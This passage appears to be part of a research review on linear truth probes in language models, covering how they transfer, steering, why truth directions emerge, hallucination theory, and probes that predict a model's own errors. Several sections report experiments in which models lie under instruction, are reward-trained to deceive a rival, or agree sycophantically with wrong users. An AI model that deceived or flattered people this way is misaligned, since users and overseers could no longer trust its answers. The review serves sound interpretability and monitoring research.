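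This is plausible, but their test is weak because they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also take activations from Llama 3.1 8B at about layer 12, where the polarity-sensitive direction is still as strong as the general one. A few layers later, in the chat version of the same model, Poulis and colleagues' probe transfers well to negated city statements. Some of the apparent difference in capability may therefore reflect how far each model has processed the sentence by the chosen layer.

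On statements about animals, Bao and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so the structure comes from the model's training, not from the probes. Probes trained on single statements also transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or", and did better with "and" on three of the six topics.

### Asking for a verdict

The experiments described so far gave the model only a statement. Poulis and colleagues also added "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the probe's direction with this prompt is almost perpendicular to its direction without the prompt, but differently worded questions give similar directions.

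The question also improves transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations classifies F0 to F2 with an average AUROC of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-operation equations transfers weakly without the question but reaches 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the question instead improves transfer from counting to simple facts. Nonsense of the same length ("Green table running bright") has no such effect.

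One of their controls suggests an explanation. When the prompt keeps the question but drops the word "Answer", the direction is again close to the one for the bare statement. After "Answer:", the probe may be detecting the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, and that signal would be the same for statements about equations and cities. Marks and Tegmark had already used patching to locate the answer in the late layers at the end of the prompt. A model writing a biography isn't being asked for a verdict, so this kind of direction might be absent when it would be useful.

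When a model lies, the answer it is about to give differs from the truth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judge statements under an instruction to answer truthfully, an instruction to answer incorrectly, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. In all three conditions, linear probes applied just before the answer could predict whether it would be "True" or "False", and they were most accurate near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

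Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives a deceptive instruction and that later layers reverse the answer. Their probes can't establish this, because each instruction had its own probe and Llama's answers under the deceptive instruction are mostly the opposite of the truth. A truth direction with its sign flipped would therefore predict those answers about as well as a direction for the planned answer would.

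They also compared sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned without labels so that each activation is a sum of a few of them. The deceptive instruction changed the average features sharply between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, while the truthful and neutral conditions stayed very similar (cosine similarity above 0.95). The model processes the deceptive instruction differently from the other two, but the comparison included no interventions, so it cannot show which features change the answer.

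In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could have been detecting either. On rival prompts, this probe predicted the true bit with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit.

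The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu then tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and was instructed to deceive rivals rather than trained to do so with rewards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just detecting a copied token. But the model deceived rivals less reliably in this version, and the game is still very different from ordinary factual knowledge.

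### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer over a wider range. Their statements cover five types of truth:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as which conclusions follow from a set of premises
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
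- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

Each type has about 1,200 statements, except the ethical type, which has 4,000. Ying and colleagues put each statement into the chat as if Llama 3.3 70B had written it, then averaged the layer 33 activations over the statement's tokens. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four.

They added two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a user who claimed to be an expert and named an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For the honest comparison, they asked the same question with a user who named the model's original choice. For expectation-inverted lies, they took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the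 world." A true statement goes against that request, so they labelled it as the lie.

Probes trained on the five types of truth scored only about 0.55 on either kind of lie. The score on inverted lies is surprising because a probe that still tracked literal truth would score near 0 under these labels, and one that tracked whether the statement complied with the request would score near 1. These probes seem to do neither consistently. A probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one.

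Sycophancy is less isolated from other falsehoods in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Probes trained on the four types other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, against 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods. They found the same difference in the Qwen models only when they penalized large probe weights more strongly.

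In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found much better transfer with closely matched prompts. Probes trained to tell wrong user opinions from right ones scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Pandey read the activation at the end of the prompt, while Ying and colleagues read activations from the answer itself. Both results could therefore hold, because a model might represent the user's mistake while reading the prompt and carry a different signal while agreeing.

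### When two directions count as similar

Ying and colleagues also asked why some pairs of domains transfer and others don't. The obvious measure is the cosine between the two probes' directions, but most of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama 70B's residual stream hardly vary in their data. Two probes can differ greatly along such dimensions without classifying anything differently. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

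cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √[(w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)]

Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the probes are w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. Their cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the activations vary little along the axis on which the probes disagree.

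Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any other probe whose readings correlate closely with it must also do well. The strong fit is therefore more informative about how to compare directions than about truth. It still means that a low ordinary cosine doesn't by itself show that a model has several unrelated notions of truth, although several studies take near-perpendicular directions, including directions for the correctness of a model's own answers, as evidence of this.

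### Joint training and held-out tasks

The probe trained on all domains could have succeeded even if the model has no general truth direction. Suppose that truth about cities moves the activations only along (1, 0), and truth about novels only along (0, 1). The direction (0.71, 0.71) then classifies both, although the model has no feature common to the two. Activations have thousands of dimensions and there are about ten domains, so joint training could easily find such a sum. Testing the probe on a domain left out of its training would be better evidence, but Ying and colleagues scored it on new examples from its training domains.

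In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested probes on tasks left out of training. They first trained a probe for the chat version of Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the same eight, which come from three tasks left out of that training: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences. The average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model itself. On Mistral 7B, the probe averaged 77%.

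Training on more tasks helped, but adding examples made little difference, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if narrow training was the problem, because each new dataset breaks another accidental correlation between truth and something else. Even a probe that had also trained on the test datasets reached only 79%, so part of the remaining error probably comes from facts the model never learned.

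Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence here for shared information about truth, but their result doesn't establish a direction in the residual stream. They joined the outputs of selected attention heads from many layers into one long vector. The same method was at least three points less accurate on the residual stream. The wrong answers also came from lists of wrong options or from GPT models, so the probe was never tested on false answers made up by the model being probed.

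Probes can also transfer poorly when they have too many dimensions to use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) restricts deception and sycophancy probes to a few directions along which activations vary as the model takes on different characters. These probes transfer better than probes with access to every dimension, presumably because they can't rely on quirks of one dataset.

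Bao and colleagues tested the transfer that matters most for confabulation, from simple statements to answers that the model wrote itself. They sampled 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each question in a set from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. Their probe, trained only on simple statements, accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. The probe therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it clearly detects something relevant but misses most errors. The test also doesn't separate invented answers from other mistakes.

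Bao and colleagues also report transfer to a different property, whether a given document supports a text. In their summarisation test, however, the true and false summaries came from separate collections, so a probe could do well by detecting differences in style.

### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues argue that directions of every degree of generality exist side by side. To show this, they use a procedure that strips them out in order:

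1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from every activation, and train again on what remains. Each round gives a new direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones, that works across all the domains.
2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
3. With all of these directions removed, train on one domain at a time.

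The first general direction had an accuracy of at least 85% on every domain. Most of the directions from the last step performed well on their own domain but near chance on the others. In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes still classified their own types perfectly, but transfer between domains survived for only some pairs.

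These results are evidence against both a single truth direction that works in every domain and a completely separate direction for each domain. They don't show what the directions represent. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, so a direction that works only for fictional truths may reflect some habit in how Gemini writes false sentences about novels. The general directions may be sums of narrower ones, since the first step trains on the domains jointly.

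For simple facts, the evidence favours narrow training data as the explanation for most probe failures. Adding negated statements, "smaller than" comparisons or rival prompts to the training data fixes the failures each exposed, and Liu and colleagues' probe works to some extent on tasks it wasn't trained on. It is still unclear whether narrow training also explains the failures on sycophantic and inverted lies, because only probes trained on those lies detect them well.

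### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what a model prefers to say. They used Llama 8B and 1,024 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. Their measure is

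diff = log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

They added each direction, multiplied by −2, to the output of the feed-forward block at layer 15 and recorded the change in diff. The average change was +0.05 for the 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. These are changes in a logarithm, not in accuracy, so if the right answer was 10 times as likely as the wrong one, adding a domain-specific direction makes it about 10.5 times as likely, and adding the general direction makes it about 9.3 times as likely.

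The specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, the wrong one more than the right one. However, the comparison favours the specific directions, since many of them come from datasets of plain facts, which SimpleQA also tests. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general direction, which Ying and colleagues think mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Because these effects are so small, a comparison with random directions of the same length would also help.

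Their preferred explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for correcting it. Jayabahu's game also found a direction that could be read but barely steered the model. In the reward-trained Gemma model, one direction recovered the secret bit perfectly, but pushing activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the push was larger than a typical activation.

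On SimpleQA, steering had the largest effects where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The effects were smallest where it preferred the wrong answer, so steering strengthened existing knowledge and rarely changed a wrong preference to a right one. A model that confabulates lacks that knowledge. The test also offers only two answers, so it can't show whether steering would stop the model from making up a different one.

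## Theory of why a truth direction should exist

Marks and Tegmark, among others, found that the residual stream separates true statements from false ones. This is puzzling because a language model is trained only to predict the next token, on text that isn't labeled as true or false. A falsehood that people often repeat is as easy to predict as a fact.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the argument that next-token prediction, combined with the way gradient descent adjusts weights, pushes models to represent concepts in general as linear directions. This would explain why a truth signal is linear, if one exists, but not why it exists.

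Two other proposals address that question, both starting from the idea that some texts are more reliable than others, so knowing whether one sentence is true helps predict the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a transformer small enough to analyse completely. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models infer what kind of author is writing.

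### True statements that occur together

Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page with one false claim, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, is more likely than most to contain another, such as that the Earth is flat.

Their evidence for this from real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 71,274 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false, and 2.1% were marked false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" makes the talks a "false" event even if the report is accurate. The figures therefore don't show that false statements cluster.

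Ravfogel and colleagues base their theory on artificial four-token sequences, x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂, in which each x is a subject, such as France, and each y is an attribute, such as Paris. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct; otherwise, both are random.

Suppose a model has memorised every g(x) and must predict y₂. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Let A be the number of attributes, and assume it is large.

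- If the model can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading, its loss is 0 on true sequences and log A on random ones.
- If it can't tell, its best option is to give g(x₂) a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its loss is then −log ρ on true sequences and log A − log(1 − ρ) on random ones.

The average difference between the two is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

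Detecting truth saves 1 bit per sequence when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to detect truth is therefore weak if most text is accurate.

### A one-layer transformer

The simplest model in the paper has one attention head and no feed-forward block. Each token has its own input axis e in the residual stream and its own output axis u, along which the model reads that token's score. Each position also has a marker, p. Attention is uniform, so it gives equal weight to every token so far. Just before the model predicts y₂, the stream is

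h = e(x₂) + p₃ + ⅓[We(x₁) + We(y₁) + We(x₂)]

Here W is the value matrix, which determines what attention brings over from each token. The formula omits W's effect on the position markers. That effect mainly leads the model to predict a subject or an attribute next. The model then normalises h by dividing it by its length before computing the scores.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained W from zero and watched its blocks appear in this order:

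1. Each subject adds the output axis of its attribute, so that "France" adds u(Paris). This is memorisation.
2. Each subject subtracts its own input axis, e(France), and each attribute subtracts its own output axis, u(Paris).
3. Each attribute adds the input axis of its subject, so that "Paris" adds e(France).

The finished matrix, with positive coefficients, has the form

We(x) = −α₁e(x) + β₁u(g(x))

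We(y) = α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂u(y)

Normalisation makes the later blocks useful to learn, because anything irrelevant in the residual stream reduces the share left for the answer. When the model predicts y₂, the contribution from "France" is irrelevant. The next token's contribution can cancel it if that token was "Paris", but not if it was "Tokyo".

To see the effect, set all four coefficients to 3. After "France Paris Italy", the contributions of the first two tokens are −3e(France) + 3u(Paris) and 3e(France) − 3u(Paris), which add up to zero. "Italy" contributes −3e(Italy) + 3u(Rome), and a third of that cancels the e(Italy) already in the stream. This leaves

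h = p₃ + u(Rome)

After "France Tokyo Italy" nothing in the first pair cancels, and

h = p₃ + u(Rome) − e(France) + u(Paris) + e(Japan) − u(Tokyo)

With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the vector has 83 entries, and the model multiplies the scores by √83 before turning them into probabilities. The results are:

| | After "France Paris Italy" | After "France Tokyo Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of h | √2 = 1.41 | √6 = 2.45 |
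| Reading along p₃ before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Reading along p₃ after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 94% | 35% |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.2% | 35% |

The model has stored the same fact about Italy in both cases, but it is much less confident after a false statement. The position marker p₃ has also become a truth direction. The value along p₃ is always 1 before normalisation, but afterwards a threshold of 0.56 separates the two sequences. The direction tracks truth only because false pairs leave a longer vector. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a similar result at the first attribute, where no linear probe can in general separate true from false pairs without normalisation, but one can with it.

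Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a version of the model without position markers learns this structure in three gradient steps, even if every training sequence is true. Truth detection in this model can therefore be a by-product of removing noise. But the result depends on keeping the attention fixed. When they also trained the attention weights, using only true sequences, the model learned to ignore the first pair and no truth signal appeared.

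When 0.1% of sequences were false, the signal still appeared in fully trained models, but later. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and 1% false sequences, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. A linear probe could suddenly separate true from false sequences after about 7,500 batches, roughly when the model became less confident after false statements.

### Tests on larger models

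Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers with feed-forward blocks on pairs of ordinary sentences, such as statements about where people work. But they trained each model on a single relation, so the experiment can't explain why a direction found with city names also works on Spanish vocabulary.

They also examined Pythia-6.9B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt ended with a factual statement that followed either true statements or false ones. The entropy gap in the table measures how much more spread out the model's prediction is after false statements than after true ones.

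| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | AUROC of a probe for true or false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Memorisation rises fastest early on, but the truth signal grows alongside it instead of appearing suddenly afterwards. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model is continually trained on new facts. More importantly, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one possible mechanism, but Pythia does not seem to use its central step.

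The theory's prediction about behaviour held up better. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences rather than two true ones before a statement about which language someone speaks made the correct language about 4.6 times less likely. Adding three times the difference between the true and false average activations at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the direction can influence how much a model relies on its stored facts, although the test covered only one relation.

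Later work on pretrained models suggests a more complicated mechanism. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied fourteen models and found that some parts of the model build the direction while others degrade it. Removing the component along the direction restored a probe's ability to read it in 17 of 18 tests on individual blocks, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

### Inferring the author

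Under the persona hypothesis, reliable authors share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that predicts text well learns to group these authors together, infers from the context which group is writing, and continues the text as that group would. Ravfogel and colleagues assume a simpler version, in which the only clue to the author's reliability is whether the previous statement was correct.

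Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. A linear probe given only the activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65% at the best layer. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The model hadn't generated the answer yet, so the probe can't have relied on it. Joshi and colleagues think the probe detected the question's style or a false assumption in the question.

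They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, while training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. The questions share little factual content, so the model probably learned a general way of answering. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a shallow one, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

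Joshi and colleagues tested where such a persona comes from in an artificial experiment, training small transformers on equations written by several "agents". Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no group of generally truthful agents.

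Probes for truthfulness worked better on new operators in the first version than in the second. In the first version, the model also gave true answers for a truthful agent on an operator that agent had never used in training, which it failed to do in the second. Both the true and the false result could be read from the model's activations before it answered, with 79 to 100% accuracy, compared with 24 to 48% for the results of unrelated operations. The model apparently computes both answers and then selects the one that matches the agent.

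### Facts the model never learned

Both accounts explain how a model chooses between answers it has stored. Joshi and colleagues explicitly exclude fabrications that have no basis in the training data, but both accounts still have implications for such fabrications.

In the one-layer model, a subject with no stored attribute has We(x) = 0. If the prompt is "France Paris" followed by such a subject, the stream is e(x₂) + p₃. This has no component along any output axis, so all 40 tokens are equally likely and the program picks one at random. The reading along p₃ is 0.71, as it was for Italy, because it reflects the statement about France. The model therefore invents an attribute while its truth reading is high. Raising the reading further wouldn't help, because the model has no stored answer to strengthen.

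Once an invented attribute is in the text, it can affect the next prediction. If the model gave its unknown subject the attribute "Tokyo" and the text then moves on to Italy, only the contribution of "Tokyo" remains uncancelled. The length of h is then 2 and the reading is 0.5, between the values for true and false statements, whether or not "Tokyo" is correct. If the attribute is also unfamiliar, no contribution remains uncancelled and the reading is 0.71, as for a true statement. The exact numbers depend on the coefficients, but no choice of coefficients would let this model distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones.

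The persona hypothesis similarly implies that a persona direction could strongly indicate a reliable author throughout an invented biography. A request for a biography of the non-existent Wilson Brown looks like the start of an encyclopaedia entry, and a model that infers a reliable author will continue in that author's style. Reliable authors usually write about people they know something about, so their biographies contain birthplaces and dates rather than admissions of ignorance.

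Neither kind of truth direction would detect a made-up answer as the model begins it. At that moment, no attribute's score stands out in the one-layer model, but this indicates missing knowledge rather than whether a statement is true.

### Why models answer anyway

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that lacks the relevant fact still gives an answer. The argument does not involve activations, or even transformers.

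For a base model, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues define a classification task in which half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

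error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its loss.

Suppose a person's birthday never occurred in training, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of the examples. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, and both this bound and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 round to 99.7%.

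Kalai and colleagues also show that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once indicates how many others the data missed. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version didn't include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

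Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after further training because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points.

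The 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how a simple remedy for hallucination scores under different grading rules. The model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would look like a decline on an ordinary leaderboard. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same remedy raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

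Explaining confabulation by training is compatible with explaining it by a direction in the residual stream. Training may favour a guess over "I don't know" because of how answers are graded, and a direction may explain how the trained model arrives at that guess. For instance, training could weaken the link between a signal that a topic is unfamiliar and the decision to abstain. Changing the grading and intervening on that signal might then both reduce confabulation, so success with one wouldn't be evidence against the other.

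The statistical argument also limits what a direction can represent. If a birthday is unrelated to everything in the training data, the model has no information about which date is right, so no direction can separate it from the 364 wrong ones. A direction could still represent whether the model has learned the person's birthday. In the 2026 experiments, four leading models abstained more often when the prompt offered a larger reward for abstaining, so they can adjust how readily they guess. The results don't show whether this adjustment depends on a single direction.

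### An argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that no probe can fully capture truth. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which says that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for all its own sentences. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a probe computes TRUE or FALSE for every sentence from a model's activations. It need not be linear.
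2. English can describe the probe and its outputs.
3. English therefore contains the sentence L: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."
4. L is true exactly when the probe's output for L is FALSE.
5. If the probe is right about every sentence, its output for L is TRUE exactly when L is true.
6. Its output for L is then TRUE exactly when it is FALSE, which is impossible. So the probe isn't right about every sentence.

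Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 resolves the ordinary liar sentence but not a variant of it. "This sentence is not true" needs a score x that equals 1 − x, so 0.5 works. But Jansma points out that no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0. Banning sentences about exact scores would avoid the problem but make the language less expressive.

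The argument is valid, but it rules out very little. An actual probe gives L a definite label, and that label is wrong either way, because L is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE. The same reasoning applies to any procedure that must label every sentence, including a panel of human fact-checkers with a fixed voting rule, so the argument isn't specific to residual streams. It also doesn't apply to a probe that may decline to answer. Such a probe could abstain on L and never be wrong, although it would then be incomplete.

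The argument still allows a probe to work on ordinary sentences, as Jansma's own demonstration shows. A probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, correctly labelled 94% of 36 new ones, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. It also correctly labelled the self-referential "This sentence is written in English", but its scores were erratic for sentences like L, which mention the probe. A probe could fail on every sentence like L and still be perfect on claims about birthplaces, which don't mention it.

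## Probes that predict errors in the model's own answers

The probes described so far mostly classify statements that the model did not write. To study a model's own errors, researchers ask it questions, check each answer against a reference, and train a probe to predict from the model's activations which answers were right.

These probes predict errors much better than chance. But errors are more common when a question is hard, a name is obscure or the model is uncertain, so a probe that detected only these conditions would still predict errors.

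### Reading the answer where it occurs

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. Many earlier probes read the last token of a response, which may have little to do with the answer in a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Orgad and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the exact answer tokens (here "Hartford"), which are the ones whose replacement would change whether the answer is right.

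The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models, Mistral first and Llama second. A token's logit is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities.

| Method | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Who a pronoun refers to (Winobias) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.40, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.59 |
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.89 |
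| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer does best on every task. On trivia, the task closest to confabulation, it beats the lowest logit by 0.10 for Mistral but by only 0.04 for Llama.

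The activation at "Hartford" comes too late to have caused the answer, though it can affect the rest of the response. The signal at the end of the question comes early enough to have caused it, but this signal is weaker and can't concern the truth of a particular answer, because the model hasn't given one yet. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

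They also left out every question that the model declined to answer, so their probes compare only right and wrong answers. An explanation of confabulation must also account for why a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one.

### Different tasks, different directions

When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most scores were above 0.5. But they counted a reversed signal as a success, and the probes rarely predicted errors better than the lowest logit, which needs no training. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and film questions, which both require recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

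Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern on seven datasets, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. The cosine between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared fewer than 15% of these entries.

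This geometric evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Ying and colleagues also showed that the ordinary cosine is a much worse predictor of transfer than a cosine weighted by how the activations vary. The sparse-probe comparison depends on the individual entries of the residual stream, which have no special status.

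The probes' failure to transfer to new datasets is harder to dismiss. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. Even the best weighted sum of the directions from the six other datasets' probes fell short. Six datasets may be too few, since the probe that Liu and colleagues trained on 41 did transfer to new tasks. But the wrong answers Liu and colleagues used weren't the model's own, so their result may not apply to probes that predict a model's own errors.

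A probe's failure to transfer from trivia to arithmetic may not matter much for confabulation. An invented birthplace and an invented date of death are both failures of factual recall, and probes transfer best between tasks that test such recall.

### Does the signal come from the question or the answer?

A probe at the exact answer could be using a comparison between the question and the answer, or information in the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these possibilities in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four question sets: TriviaQA, PopQA (which includes many obscure entities), HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and Natural Questions (real Google searches).

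Their first clue came from measuring how strongly the attention from each question token to later positions affected the probe's loss. The values formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues then ran three experiments on the probes:

1. They blocked attention. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the important tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". For a probe at layer k, they set the attention from all later positions to these tokens to zero in layers 1 to k. If the probe's verdict changed, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect.
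2. They patched tokens. Starting from correctly answered questions, they replaced the subject with one from another question, which normally makes the answer wrong. The probe's verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases.
3. They removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

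Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known entities. Luo and colleagues conclude that truthfulness signals depend on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has learned the fact, and on patterns in the answer itself when it hasn't.

A simpler explanation for much of this may be that the probe tends to output "wrong" whenever it lacks information about the question. Blocking the question would then change its "right" predictions to "wrong" and leave its "wrong" predictions unchanged. The question-anchored cases would be those the probe had labeled "right", so they would be more accurate and involve more famous entities. The other two experiments also remove the match between question and answer, so they would give similar results. Comparing changes from "right" to "wrong" with changes in the other direction would test this explanation.

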